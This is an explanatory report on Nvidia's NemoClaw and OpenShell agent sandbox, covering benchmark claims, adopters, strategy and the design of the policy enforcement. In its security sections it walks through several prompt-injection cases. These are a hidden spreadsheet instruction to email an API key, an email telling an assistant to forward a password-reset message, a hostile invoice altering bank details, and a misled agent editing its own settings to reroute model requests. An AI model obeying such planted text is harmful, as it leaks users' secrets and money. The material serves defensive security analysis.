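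Nvidia claimed that Ultra runs up to five times as fast as comparable open models and costs up to 30% less on agent tasks. It attributed the saving to Ultra using fewer tokens on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work. Nvidia also trained Ultra to work with several harnesses, including OpenClaw and two competitors, Hermes Agent and LangChain Deep Agents.

Nvidia added both competitors to NemoClaw. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, is an always-on agent that saves successful methods and reuses them. LangChain's Deep Agents Code is mainly a coding agent run from a terminal. By August, Nvidia's *Explore and Build Claws* offered a choice of the three harnesses, and in late October Nvidia's documentation listed a fourth, Pi, as a release candidate.

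*Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (Dotson, 2026) reported an addition to the Nemotron range in October. Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super and a model called Nemotron 3.5 Decision at its Washington conference in December. *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source* (Delgado, 2026) reports that OpenShell was coming to Perplexity's Portable Computer and to Arc, a desktop agent from the business-software company ServiceNow.

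Nvidia has kept OpenClaw as NemoClaw's default agent without making NemoClaw's future depend on it. A user who runs the standard command gets OpenClaw unless they name another agent, and Nvidia says it still contributes to the project. OpenClaw also had the most complete support in October, when Nvidia listed Hermes as tested but did not yet claim that it matched OpenClaw for production use. But the December product page lists Hermes first, LangChain second and OpenClaw third, and most of the uses it advertises are specialised engineering jobs rather than personal tasks such as clearing an inbox.

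### Did the LangChain version match the best models at a tenth of the cost?

The best-known performance claim for NemoClaw comes from the Deep Agents version, which LangChain and Nvidia launched on 8 July. LangChain (2026) reported that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 0.86 on its own tests and that the whole run cost $4.48, compared with $43.48 for the model with the closest score. Nvidia claimed that Ultra had the highest accuracy of any open model and matched the best closed models on business tasks, without being retrained.

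LangChain got this result by changing the harness. It ran the tests, looked for the causes of the failures, and adjusted the instructions, the tool descriptions and the middleware, which is the code between the model and its tools. A tutorial from NVIDIA shows how one such change worked. In one test, Ultra had to find the last non-empty line of a long file. The harness's reading tool returned only the first 100 lines, each containing only the letter x. Ultra took these for the whole file and answered "x", but the correct answer, "opal-fox-91", was further down.

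The fix was a few lines of middleware. Whenever the tool returned a full page, the middleware added a note that the file probably continued, with instructions for reading the next part. Ultra had failed all three tests of this kind and now passed them. Its average on the full set rose from 94 to 96 out of 127. This is a real improvement in the agent and would help with any long file.

*Frontier Agents at 10x lower cost* (Acheampong, 2026) reports a considerably higher headline score of 86.6%, or 110 of 127 tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 83.4% and Kimi K2.6 scored 82.7%, so Ultra led the next open model by about four tests. Results vary between runs, and a lead of that size could easily shrink.

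The comparison also favoured Ultra, because LangChain had tuned the harness for it and reported no similar effort for DeepSeek or Kimi. In the tutorial, Ultra scored 94, or 74%, before the tuning. If the two sets of runs are comparable, that score would have put it behind both rivals. DeepSeek and Kimi might also have improved with similar tuning.

Tuning against the tests that later produce the score also risks overfitting, where fixes help only with the particular questions in the set. According to Acheampong, who works for the cloud company Crusoe, LangChain kept fixing failures until the score stopped improving. Some fixes, like the one for long files, will carry over to other work, but others may not. Nvidia's tutorial recommends keeping some tests hidden during tuning, then checking the result on them. Neither company reported a separate score on hidden tests for the July result.

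The cost claim is better supported. Acheampong identifies the expensive closed model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and puts Ultra's accuracy within a couple of percentage points of it. Dividing each model's total cost by 127 gives about 3.5 cents a test for Ultra and 34 cents for Opus, counting only tokens. Over 100 tasks of this size, Ultra would save about $31. If it failed two more of those tasks than Opus, the saving would disappear if each extra failure cost more than about $15 to fix. A company with many cheap, easily checked tasks would benefit most.

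Other open models also had low costs. *Open models have crossed a threshold*, daily.dev's summary of another LangChain evaluation, reports that GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.7 matched closed models on core agent tasks at an eighth to a tenth of the cost. A closed model, Claude Opus 4.8, helped build the open alternative by diagnosing Ultra's failure and writing the fix in the tutorial's automated example.

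The benchmark supports using an inexpensive open model with a harness that suits it. It did not test OpenShell's protection, the part of NemoClaw that companies needed most in March.

### Who uses NemoClaw?

Before the launch, Nvidia was reportedly in talks with Salesforce, Cisco, Google, Adobe and CrowdStrike. None of them was among the NemoClaw users Nvidia named in June. CrowdStrike appeared in the same announcement, but for using Nemotron models in its security agents.

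Most of the users Nvidia named sell software to engineers. The verbs in Nvidia's announcement, "using", "integrating" and "piloting", describe very different amounts of progress.

| Company | What it was building | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | ChipStack AI Super Agent, which designs and verifies chips | Using OpenShell to secure the agent, with Nvidia as the first customer for autonomous verification |
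| Dassault Systèmes | Long-running agents for design, simulation and manufacturing on its 3DEXPERIENCE platform | Using NemoClaw and OpenShell to turn the agent platform into a product |
| Siemens | Fuse EDA AI Agent, which coordinates tools for designing chips and circuit boards | Integrating NemoClaw and OpenShell |
| Synopsys | Always-on agents for chip design | Working with Nvidia to build them |
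| Foxconn | Nurabot and CoDoctor for healthcare, and MoMClaw for factories | Piloting NemoClaw in the healthcare products and building MoMClaw |

Cadence had the strongest claim to a working deployment, because its agent had a customer, Nvidia itself. The announcement mentions only OpenShell in connection with ChipStack, although it lists Cadence among NemoClaw's users. Dassault and Siemens were still putting the software into their products. Synopsys was at an earlier stage, and Nvidia described full autonomy there as a goal.

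Cadence is also the only one of the five with a reported result. By December, NVIDIA was saying on its product page that Cadence had "reduced RTL verification from weeks to hours". RTL is the code that describes a chip's logic before engineers turn it into a physical layout, and verification means checking that this logic behaves as intended. Errors missed at this stage can be very expensive, so engineers spend a lot of time on it.

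Nvidia published the figure without saying which chip was involved, how many engineers worked on it, how the speed-up was measured, or how many errors the agent found or missed. The missing error counts matter most because a team stops verification when it has tested enough cases to trust the design, so an agent could also finish sooner by testing fewer cases. The speed-up may well be real, but its only public source is a company that supplies the software and was the first to use the agent.

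Nvidia said in its June announcement that companies "can compress" weeks of engineering into hours. This is what Nvidia expects, and the announcement includes no individual measurements for Dassault, Siemens, Synopsys or Foxconn.

Several other well-known companies were involved with parts of the package. SAP, Red Hat and Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, were adding OpenShell to their products, and Microsoft was working with Nvidia to bring it to Windows. Palantir was integrating Nemotron models. *NVIDIA & LangChain launch open stack for AI agents* (Mitchell, 2026) lists the medical-software company Abridge, the telecoms supplier Amdocs and the file-storage company Box as early adopters. Nvidia describes these three as embedding specialised agents in their platforms, which doesn't establish that they had installed NemoClaw. The consulting firm EY was a seller as well as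 a user, building a business around helping clients to use NemoClaw.

ServiceNow's Arc agent is an example of an announcement coming well before the finished product. In June Nvidia wrote that ServiceNow had "secured" Arc with OpenShell. Six months later Delgado wrote that OpenShell was "coming to" Arc. The statements could refer to different versions, but a reader in June would reasonably have thought the work was finished.

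On this evidence, OpenShell has spread further than NemoClaw as a whole. That makes sense for companies like SAP and ServiceNow, which already have agents and customers and mainly need a trusted way to confine the agents.

### Why does Nvidia give it away?

Nvidia profits when agents use more tokens, and they use so many largely because the harness resends the whole context to the model at every turn. If a job begins with 10,000 tokens of context and each turn adds 1,000, the model will have processed 390,000 tokens after 20 turns. A chatbot answering one question with the same starting context would process 10,000.

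Agents can also start other agents, each with its own loop. Huang calls this growth the agentic scaling law. The name recalls AI's older scaling laws, which researchers based on measurements of how models improve with more data and computing power. Huang's claim about how AI use multiplies is looser, but the mechanism is sound.

Computing demand grows more slowly than the token count, however, because suppliers can store and reuse their work on text that the model has already processed. In July Crusoe charged $1 per million new input tokens for Nemotron 3 Ultra and $0.25 per million reused ones. At those prices, reuse would cut the input cost of the 20-turn job from 39 cents to about 12 cents, which is still 12 times the cost of the single question.

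Free software helps this business by removing a reason not to run agents, so Nvidia can profit from NemoClaw without charging for it. A company that rejects OpenClaw as unsafe buys no computing power for it. If the same company decides that OpenShell makes it safe enough to run a thousand agents, those agents will need chips, and Nvidia is the most likely supplier.

Always-on agents also give people a reason to buy a separate computer. Nvidia's launch material recommended its GeForce gaming PCs, its RTX Pro workstations, and two desktop AI machines, the DGX Spark and the larger DGX Station. heise online's *NemoClaw* described the release as part of a strategy to run agents on dedicated local systems as well as in data centres. Nvidia's models also give buyers a reason to spend more on hardware. At four bits per parameter, Nemotron 3 Ultra needs about 275 gigabytes for its weights alone, but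 a DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory. To use the model, a Spark owner has to link several Sparks, buy a DGX Station or rent the model from a cloud company.

Nvidia argued this more strongly in December, when Delgado announced that owners could link up to eight Sparks to run very large models. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026) connects the campaign for local models with a fall in GPU rental prices in Asia after the United States closed routes for smuggling the chips into China. Local machines give Nvidia another set of customers when the rental market weakens.

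Agents also need central processors, or CPUs. A graphics chip runs the model, but a CPU does most of the processing when the agent searches the web, tests code or starts a new sandbox. Nvidia now sells a CPU called Vera, which it promotes on the NemoClaw page, together with OpenShell, as a more efficient way to govern agents "at industrial scale". If each agent needs a sandbox, a company with thousands of agents needs a lot of CPU capacity. Intel and AMD have long supplied most of that capacity, so Nvidia could take sales from them.

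Nvidia also gains as a customer. It designs some of the most complicated chips in the world, and Cadence's agent could help it check them faster.

### Is this the CUDA strategy again?

Nvidia has given away software to sell chips before. It introduced CUDA in 2006 and, as Huang told Fridman, put it on every GeForce gaming card at a heavy loss to win developers. Few gamers had any use for it, but researchers and students could buy the cards in ordinary shops.

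The bet took years to pay off. In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto used two GeForce cards to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that helped start the modern AI boom. Developers have since built much AI software around CUDA, which is a large part of why customers find it hard to leave Nvidia.

Like CUDA, NemoClaw is free and is meant to become the standard before the market settles. It costs Nvidia much less than CUDA because it adds nothing to the cost of making a chip, but it also does much less to lock customers in. Nvidia controls CUDA and designed it for its own chips, so programs written for it need work before they can run on a competitor's. Anyone may copy NemoClaw, remove the Nvidia models and publish the result.

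The skills that Nvidia released in June create a stronger tie to its hardware. They teach agents to use CUDA-X, a set of libraries built on CUDA that includes cuDF, which processes very large tables, and cuOpt, which plans routes and schedules. If an agent routinely uses cuDF, its owner has a reason to keep an Nvidia GPU available, much as human programmers did once they used CUDA. Nvidia also offers these skills through the marketplaces for Claude Code and Hermes, so it can benefit from agents whose owners have never installed NemoClaw.

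### Does NemoClaw need Nvidia hardware?

Early press reports said that NemoClaw would work without Nvidia chips, and the documentation supports this. In May the minimum requirements were four virtual CPU cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of free disk space, and did not include a GPU. An ordinary office computer could meet them. In October Nvidia's main tested platform was Linux with Docker, and Macs with Apple's own chips worked with some limitations.

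The choice of models is just as open. Nvidia had tested hosted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by October. Users could also run a model on their own machine through Ollama, a free program that works on Macs. So someone with a MacBook can use NemoClaw without buying anything from Nvidia, although a hosted model may well run on Nvidia chips in someone else's data centre.

Some of the faster ways to run a model locally require Nvidia hardware. NemoClaw can install and manage vLLM, a program for serving models efficiently, or use Nvidia's own equivalent, NIM. Both need an Nvidia GPU, and Nvidia does not support graphics chips from AMD, Intel or Apple for this purpose. Nvidia evidently cares more about where the model runs than about who trained it, since the default model that NemoClaw installs with vLLM on a DGX Spark is a version of Qwen 3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

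NemoClaw supported Nvidia's own hardware less completely than the advertising suggested. Nvidia included GeForce PCs and RTX Pro workstations in the launch announcement in March and still listed them on the product page in December. But in October the support list marked the graphics cards in these machines as "Deferred" on Linux, which Nvidia defines as planned but not yet validated, with an instruction not to claim support. Owners could still run NemoClaw with a hosted model, or switch on an experimental option to use the card. The DGX Spark, which Nvidia sells as a complete machine for AI work, had full tested status.

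## How does NemoClaw limit what an agent can do?

NemoClaw runs an agent inside a sandbox and enforces a written policy from outside it, so an agent misled by text it reads cannot change the policy. The agent may still make bad decisions, but it can act on them only with the files, programs and network addresses that the policy allows.

Suppose an employee asks an OpenClaw agent for a report on third-quarter sales. The agent has to read a spreadsheet and send the figures to a language model for analysis. Some of the sales are in euros, so the agent tries to fetch an exchange rate from an unapproved website. A different part of NemoClaw controls each of these steps.

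### Why enforce the rules from outside?

The simplest way to restrict the agent would be to instruct it to "contact only approved websites," but this would work only if the model complied, because nothing else would check what the agent does. Summer Yue's instruction to wait failed because the harness dropped it from a long conversation. Text hidden in a web page could also lead the model to ignore an instruction.

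Harnesses such as Claude Code and Cursor therefore have guardrails in their own code. These guardrails don't disappear when a conversation gets long, but an agent with full access to its machine may be able to edit the harness's files or start another program that ignores them. In its launch post for OpenShell, NVIDIA objected to "guardrails living inside the same process they're supposed to be guarding".

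OpenShell leaves those guardrails in place and adds checks in separate programs and in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Nvidia calls this out-of-process enforcement and compares it to a web browser, which keeps each tab separate and controls what the page inside may do. The company claims that even an agent controlled by an attacker cannot override the policy. That follows from the design if neither the kernel nor OpenShell has a flaw the attacker can exploit.

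In its launch post, Nvidia also gives a broader reason for the design, arguing that a long-running agent needs safety, capability and autonomy at the same time and that existing approaches can reliably deliver only two. If the sales agent can't access the spreadsheet, the employee can safely leave it alone, but it can't write the report. If it has access but needs approval for every step, it can write the report safely, but the employee has to supervise it. If it has full access and needs no approval, it can finish the report unattended, but nothing prevents it from publishing the figures.

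OpenShell eases this conflict by letting people make most of the decisions in advance. An operator, the person responsible for the sandbox, permits one folder and one model, and the agent can then work without interruption until it needs something else. The conflict remains because the operator has to guess what the job will require. Broadening the policy reduces interruptions but lets a misled agent do more harm.

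### What does each part do?

The user works mainly with `nemoclaw`, a command-line tool that runs on the host machine, outside the sandbox. It prompts the user for setup choices and sends instructions to OpenShell. By default, it also sends Nvidia a record of each completed operation, including software versions and model names. Nvidia says these records exclude user content and credentials, and users can turn off the reporting.

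As of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA's *Architecture Details* describes how NemoClaw applies a blueprint. NemoClaw first finds the blueprint package and checks that it suits the installed versions of OpenShell and the agent. It then verifies the package's digest, a short fingerprint of its contents, so an altered blueprint fails the check. Next it plans which sandbox, rules and connections to create or update, applies the plan by running OpenShell commands, and reports the status.

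At the end of November, NemoClaw's version check accepted only OpenShell 0.0.116 in the installations that NemoClaw manages, although NVIDIA was already documenting the 0.1 series. Companies therefore can't assume that NemoClaw includes a newly documented OpenShell feature.

OpenShell's gateway normally runs on the host too, where it stores the credentials and manages the sandbox. OpenClaw's own gateway is a different program that runs inside the sandbox. According to NemoClaw's documentation, OpenShell's gateway both manages policies and checks the requests that leave the sandbox. NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a product page from November, instead describes a supervisor attached to each sandbox that checks the requests, while the gateway manages policies for many sandboxes. In both accounts, the check happens outside the agent's own programs.

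The sandbox is a Docker container, an environment with its own files that shares the host's kernel. In May, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the gateway ran in its own container, which held a small Kubernetes cluster, and the sandbox ran inside that cluster. By the end of November, new installations no longer included the cluster by default. Descriptions of NemoClaw from the first half of the year may therefore be out of date about where each part runs, even if they describe the protections correctly.

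The last part is a small plugin for OpenClaw. Before each turn, it adds the sandbox's name and a summary of the file and network rules to the model's context. It also adds instructions to try permitted actions before reporting that they are impossible, and to distinguish a policy refusal from an ordinary network fault. Without this information, the agent might waste many turns trying to fix a connection that OpenShell had blocked.

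The plugin also withholds all tools for a turn if the operator has switched web search off and any part of the request calls for outside research. An employee who asked for a sales summary and "the latest market news" in one message would get neither done properly. This section's main example assumes that web search is on. Because the plugin runs in the same process as OpenClaw's gateway, it doesn't meet Nvidia's standard for a security boundary. It is useful for keeping a cooperative agent informed, but the limits that matter are in OpenShell.

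### What does a policy look like?

Operators write policies in YAML, a plain-text format that uses indentation to show which settings belong together. A short, illustrative policy for the sales agent might look like this:

```yaml
version: 1

filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]

landlock:
  compatibility: best_effort

network_policies:
  sales_orders:
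    endpoints:
      - host: sales.example.com
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow:
              method: GET
              path: "/orders/**"
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The first part lets the agent read three system folders and write to two working folders. The network part lets one program, the download tool curl, connect to the company's sales system on the usual port for encrypted web traffic. Curl may use only GET, the web's method for fetching something, and only for addresses that begin with `/orders/`, so it can look up a customer's order but can't use DELETE to remove one. A Python script can't connect directly because the entry does not name Python.

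A program can't get around this by calling itself curl. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices* explained in May that OpenShell uses the kernel to identify which file is actually running. OpenShell also computes a fingerprint of the program the first time it connects, and refuses later connections if someone has swapped the file, because the fingerprint no longer matches.

Encryption normally hides a request's method and path from anyone between the program and the website. To check them, OpenShell creates a temporary certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the programs inside trust it. Its proxy, a relay that all outgoing traffic must pass through, can then decrypt a request, check it and send it on over another encrypted connection. The line `protocol: rest` turns on these checks. Without it, OpenShell checks only the program, host and port, and the agent can send anything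 once the connection is open.

The line `enforcement: enforce` also matters because the default in May was `audit`, in which OpenShell records a forbidden method or path but still forwards the request. Nvidia recommended starting in that mode to find mistakes in the rules, then switching to enforcement. If an operator had listed the permitted methods but forgotten this line, OpenShell would have recorded the request that deleted the order without stopping it. Even in audit mode, OpenShell would still have blocked requests to any address the policy didn't list.

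NemoClaw comes with a policy, so most users don't have to write one from scratch. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* divides the protections into five layers. As of 1 December, they worked as follows:

| Layer | Default | Can the operator change it while the sandbox runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | The agent can write to `/sandbox` and `/tmp` and can only read system folders | No, the main rules require a new sandbox |
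| Processes | The agent has no administrator rights and cannot make dangerous requests to the kernel | No, changes require a new sandbox |
| Network | OpenShell blocks every address that the policy does not list | Yes |
| Models | The agent reaches its model through a managed connection and never receives the real key | Yes |
| Gateway access | Browsers and other clients have to pair with the system before using it | No, the user sets this during setup |

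Website access can be changed while an agent is running because the agent may discover halfway through a job that it needs another site, and restarting everything would be a nuisance. Access to system folders is fixed because an agent seldom needs different ones, and fixing the rule prevents anyone from loosening it in a hurry.

Keeping the rules in a file also makes them easier to supervise. NVIDIA's *How do I define an AI agent's security policy in a file* (2026) suggests that security teams review policy changes the way programmers review code, by comparing the old and new versions before the new one takes effect. A reviewer could see in a few seconds that someone had added POST to the sales rule.

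### Reading the spreadsheet

The employee first copies the spreadsheet into `/sandbox`. When the model requests the file, OpenClaw tries to open it, and the kernel checks whether this is allowed using Landlock, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can use. The policy lists `/sandbox` as readable and writable, so the file opens without anyone's approval.

Landlock also applies to any program the agent starts. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock*, a set of rules restricts the thread (a single line of execution within a program) that adopts it and that thread's future children. If the agent writes a Python script to add up the sales, the script has the same file permissions as the agent. It can save a chart in `/sandbox`, but it can't replace curl with a doctored copy, because curl is in a read-only folder. The employee's other documents are normally out of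 reach because nobody has put them in the container.

Under the default setting, `best_effort`, the sandbox starts without Landlock on Linux kernels older than 5.13, which don't support it. The sandbox then relies on ordinary file permissions and the container's own limits. OpenShell logs a serious warning, but an operator has to look for it. A company that runs OpenShell directly can choose `hard_requirement`, which stops the sandbox from starting if any of the file rules can't take effect. In an August preview of NVIDIA's documentation, *Understand Filesystem Controls* described `best_effort` as a fixed default in NemoClaw and advised users to run a recent kernel.

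A second Linux feature, seccomp, limits a program's system calls, which are requests to the kernel to do things like open files, start other programs and use the network. A task like adding up a column of sales needs only common calls. OpenShell blocks rarer ones that could help a program escape from its container, such as those that attach new file systems or read another program's memory. The agent also runs as an ordinary user without administrator rights. OpenShell puts all these restrictions in place before it starts the agent's program.

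OpenClaw keeps its settings, skills and plugins in `/sandbox/.openclaw`, a folder inside the sandbox that the agent can write to by default. The agent needs this access to install new skills, but a misled agent can also use it to change its own settings, for instance to send its model requests to an attacker's server. OpenShell would still block that server unless the policy allowed it. Nvidia therefore tells operators to treat the OpenShell policy as the boundary and to assume that the agent's settings can change. For sensitive work, it recommended in August that they lock the folder after setup.

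### Calling the model without the key

The agent now has the figures and needs a model to analyse them. Hosted models require an API key, a secret that identifies the paying customer. NemoClaw keeps the real key in the gateway's credential store, where the agent cannot reach it, and gives the agent a placeholder, a piece of text that stands for the key and does not work elsewhere.

If the operator has chosen Nvidia's hosted service, OpenClaw addresses its request to that service and includes the placeholder. OpenShell checks the calling program and the request's destination, method and path. It then replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. As of 1 December, the built-in rules for this service only let the agent submit a conversation to a model and fetch the list of available models, so it can't use the key for other functions the service may offer.

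Suppose one cell of the spreadsheet contains a hidden instruction to email the API key to a stranger. Even if the agent complied, the stranger would receive only the placeholder. OpenShell also ties each key to particular destinations. According to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, if the agent sends a placeholder to the wrong address, OpenShell rejects the request, even when the policy lets the agent visit that address for other reasons. Slack and Telegram credentials are protected the same way. However, OpenShell's handling of keys doesn't protect the account behind them, so a misled agent could still run up a large bill by calling the model repeatedly.

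Nvidia rebuilt the way agents reach their models in 2026. In the spring, agents used `inference.local`, an address that exists only inside the sandbox. In *Improvements to inference routing*, a design discussion on Nvidia's GitHub site, pimlock listed the drawbacks: the address served a single model, every sandbox on the same gateway shared it, and requests to it skipped both the policy engine and the check on which program was calling.

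By October, new sandboxes that used Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or OpenRouter had their own connections, which NVIDIA's *About Inference Routing* calls sandbox-attached providers. Each sandbox keeps a record of its provider, so changing one agent's model no longer affects the others. OpenShell also now checks the calling program. Later releases extended this to many custom and local models. At the end of November, some connections still used `inference.local`, including those to Nvidia's local model server and those of many sandboxes created before the change.

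### Does the privacy router decide what is private?

The sales figures still leave the company if the model runs in somebody else's data centre. In its launch post, Nvidia promised a "privacy router" that would keep sensitive context on the device with local open models, and use models such as Claude and GPT only when policy allowed. This sounds like software that reads each request, recognises confidential figures and keeps them on the device.

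The router that Nvidia documented is simpler. According to Nvidia's *Inference Routing*, when the router receives a request to `inference.local`, it removes any credentials that came from the sandbox, keeps only approved headers (the labels that accompany a web request), adds the real credentials and forwards the request to a model the operator chose in advance. The sample code in Nvidia's *Configure Inference Routing* sets the model to "anything" and the key to "unused", and the request still works because the router replaces both.

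Pimlock described routing by content as a longer-term goal and wrote that OpenShell would first need to support several providers at once. Nvidia has since made progress on that support, but its documentation up to the start of December still describes an operator choosing the model, with no automatic check for confidential content. NemoClaw has an option called Model Router that picks a model for each request. According to Nvidia's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview* from June, it picks from a pool of Nvidia models, so it doesn't decide between a private model and an outside one.

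For the sales report, the operator therefore has to choose the model before the agent starts. If the figures are confidential, the operator can select a model that runs locally through Ollama, as Nvidia recommends for sensitive work. The agent can't switch to a cloud model if the local one performs poorly. But if the operator selects a cloud model, every figure the agent puts in its context goes to the model's provider.

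A company that wants a strong cloud model for public research and a local one for its accounts can set up two sandboxes. Someone then has to make sure the accounts go into the sandbox with the local model. This is less sophisticated than the launch post suggested, but an auditor can check a fixed choice. A router that chose a model for each prompt would sometimes choose the wrong one.

### Which addresses can the agent reach?

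A third Linux feature, the network namespace, gives the sandbox its own private view of the network. The only way out is a virtual cable to OpenShell's proxy. A hostile program could normally bypass a proxy by ignoring its proxy settings, but inside the sandbox it would then have no route to the internet.

The proxy starts with a short list of permitted addresses. In July, NVIDIA's *Network Policies* listed five groups of addresses for an OpenClaw sandbox: Nvidia's model service, the ClawHub marketplace, OpenClaw's main site, OpenClaw's documentation, and the npm software store. OpenClaw could only read from the last two. It could read from and send to ClawHub, where researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills in February. NemoClaw doesn't block such skills by default, but they would be subject to the same limits as the agent.

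Most users will have a longer list, because setup adds permissions according to a "tier". At the start of December the default tier, Balanced, added npm, the Python and Homebrew software stores, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. With these permissions, the agent can install the tools it needs without asking, including tools written by strangers. For npm, Nvidia also stopped checking individual requests because the check broke the connection in a current version of Node.js. The Restricted tier adds none of these permissions, so it comes closest to the "deny by default" that Nvidia advertises.

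Open instead adds services such as Slack, Outlook and Jira. Personal, a newer tier, lets every program in the sandbox contact almost any address on the two standard web ports without approval, so the exchange-rate request would go through. Nvidia advises using Personal only for trusted work with trusted data, which is hard to guarantee for an agent that reads the open web. NemoClaw can't remove this tier from an existing sandbox, so an operator who changes their mind has to create a new one.

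Some addresses are blocked in every tier, including the one that cloud companies use to give a server its credentials. An operator cannot approve that address by mistake, even if the agent gives a plausible reason for the request.

### Contacting an unlisted site

The sales agent runs on the Balanced tier with the extra rule for the company's sales system. Through a web search, the agent finds a page of exchange rates at `rates.example.com` and tries to fetch it with curl. The connection reaches the proxy, which looks for a policy entry that matches the host, port and program. The policy allows curl to contact the sales system but doesn't list the exchange-rate site, so OpenShell blocks the connection. The agent receives error 403, the standard web code for "forbidden".

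OpenShell also records the attempt. According to NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026), an entry contains the destination, port, program and decision. Here, it would show that `/usr/bin/curl` tried to reach `rates.example.com` on port 443 and that OpenShell denied the request. The earlier call to the model would appear as allowed. These records cover outgoing connections, so they would not show that the agent had opened the spreadsheet.

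Companies that need a complete record should check their logging before they rely on it. In an autumn release, NVIDIA noted that NemoClaw tries to turn on OpenShell's structured audit log when someone inspects a sandbox's logs. This implies that the log may be off until then and may lack earlier events.

The operator runs `openshell term` to open a live display in the terminal, which shows the blocked request's host, port and program. The operator can then approve or deny the request. If the operator denies it, the agent can't get the exchange rate from that site. With the plugin's guidance, the agent should finish the report with the euro sales listed separately and explain why it didn't convert them.

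If the operator approves, OpenShell adds the site to the running sandbox's policy, and the agent can try again without a restart. In July, Nvidia said an approval lasted for the session. By 1 December, its security guide had clarified that the approval is saved as a revision of the policy and survives restarts until someone destroys the sandbox. Approving one exchange-rate request therefore gives the agent access to the site for weeks if nobody rebuilds the sandbox. Nvidia warns operators to be especially careful with domains that host files from many people, since approval lets the agent fetch anything on them.

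An operator who wants to give less can write the rule by hand:

```
openshell policy update sales-agent \
  --add-endpoint rates.example.com:443:read-only:rest:enforce \
  --binary /usr/bin/curl --wait
```

This lets curl read from the site but stops it from using POST to upload a file. NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* defines `read-only` as allowing GET and two related methods for getting information about a page or server. Even with `read-only` set, a program can send data to the site by putting it in the address it requests, so the operator still has to trust the site.

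Operators can also let the agent draft the rule. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes an OpenShell feature, off by default, that lets a blocked agent propose a narrow change and give its reasons. A person outside the sandbox has to approve the change before it takes effect. Nvidia treats the rule as what the person approves and the agent's explanation only as background. Nvidia is right to do this, because a misled agent could give a sensible reason for visiting an attacker's site.

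By November, OpenShell also had a "policy prover", which uses formal logic to check a policy against a boundary the operator has set. If the company had decided that no agent may change sales records, the prover could confirm that a proposed policy follows this rule or identify a specific action that would break it. It also accounts for permissions that come with a model provider or other service, which a reviewer reading only the policy file could miss.

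Once the report is finished, the operator can remove the exchange-rate site with another command. OpenShell then closes connections that programs opened under the old rules, so a download in progress loses its access. The gateway normally rejects a new policy that contains a mistake and keeps the current one running. If a faulty policy gets past that check, OpenShell by default blocks all new outgoing connections until someone supplies a valid policy, which could leave the agent idle overnight.

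## How much protection does NemoClaw give?

NemoClaw protects the computer an agent runs on better than it protects the information the agent is allowed to use. An agent misled by a web page will usually fail if it tries to delete the owner's documents or contact a site the operator hasn't approved. But it can still send a confidential file through an approved channel. Researchers also found serious flaws in 2026 in the protection itself.

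### Huang's "two out of three" rule

About 37 minutes into Huang's interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman said that NemoClaw "makes sure that it's secure". Huang replied that an agent can access sensitive information, execute code and communicate externally, and that Nvidia could keep things safe by allowing any two of these at a time, "but not all three".

For example, an agent can't leak a payroll file if it can read the file and run code but can't contact anyone, or if it can run code and browse the web but can't access the file. Huang's rule also permits an agent that can read the file and send messages but can't run code, and that agent is much less obviously safe.

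Under two older rules, that agent would count as dangerous if it also read text from strangers. In June 2025 Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, says that an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally.

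| What the rule counts | Huang (2026) | Willison (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to sensitive information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading untrusted text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running code | Yes | No | Not separately |
| Communicating externally | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one property with changing things |

An email assistant that can read an inbox and send replies but can't run code has two of Huang's three abilities, so it passes his test. A stranger could send it an email with a hidden instruction to forward the most recent password-reset message. If the model followed the instruction, the stranger would get the message without any code running. Willison's and Meta's rules would both flag this assistant.

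Meta's rule also covers harm that involves no leak. For example, an agent that can't run code or make outside connections might read suppliers' invoices and update the company's payment records. A hostile invoice could cause it to change a supplier's bank account number, and the company would pay a thief. Huang's and Willison's rules allow this agent, but Meta's doesn't, because the agent reads untrusted text, has access to a sensitive system and can change it.

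Huang may have left out untrusted text because agents like OpenClaw read it constantly. But if every agent reads untrusted text, Willison's rule requires the operator to remove either the private data or the outside communication. Huang's rule also lets the operator remove code execution instead, which leaves the email assistant exposed.

He still had good reason to worry about code. An agent that can write programs has more ways to disguise and send data, and can search the sandbox for weaknesses. It can also do more damage by mistake. Code execution would be a sensible fourth item on Willison's list, but a poor substitute for untrusted text.

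### Does NemoClaw enforce the rule?

An ordinary NemoClaw setup gives an agent all three abilities in Huang's rule. The sales agent in the previous section can run code, since OpenClaw starts programs inside the sandbox. It has access to sensitive information once the employee copies in the spreadsheet. It can also communicate externally, because several addresses on NemoClaw's default list both supply and accept data.

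The table shows what Nvidia permitted at the start of December for some of the main addresses, assuming the default Balanced tier and Nvidia's hosted model.

| Address | What the agent may do there |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's model service | Submit conversations, including any file contents in them, and list the available models |
| ClawHub | Read from and send to any page |
| OpenClaw's documentation | Read only |
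| npm software store | Anything the store accepts, since OpenShell doesn't inspect these requests |
| Python software store | Read only |
| Hugging Face | Download models and data, and send requests to its model-running service |

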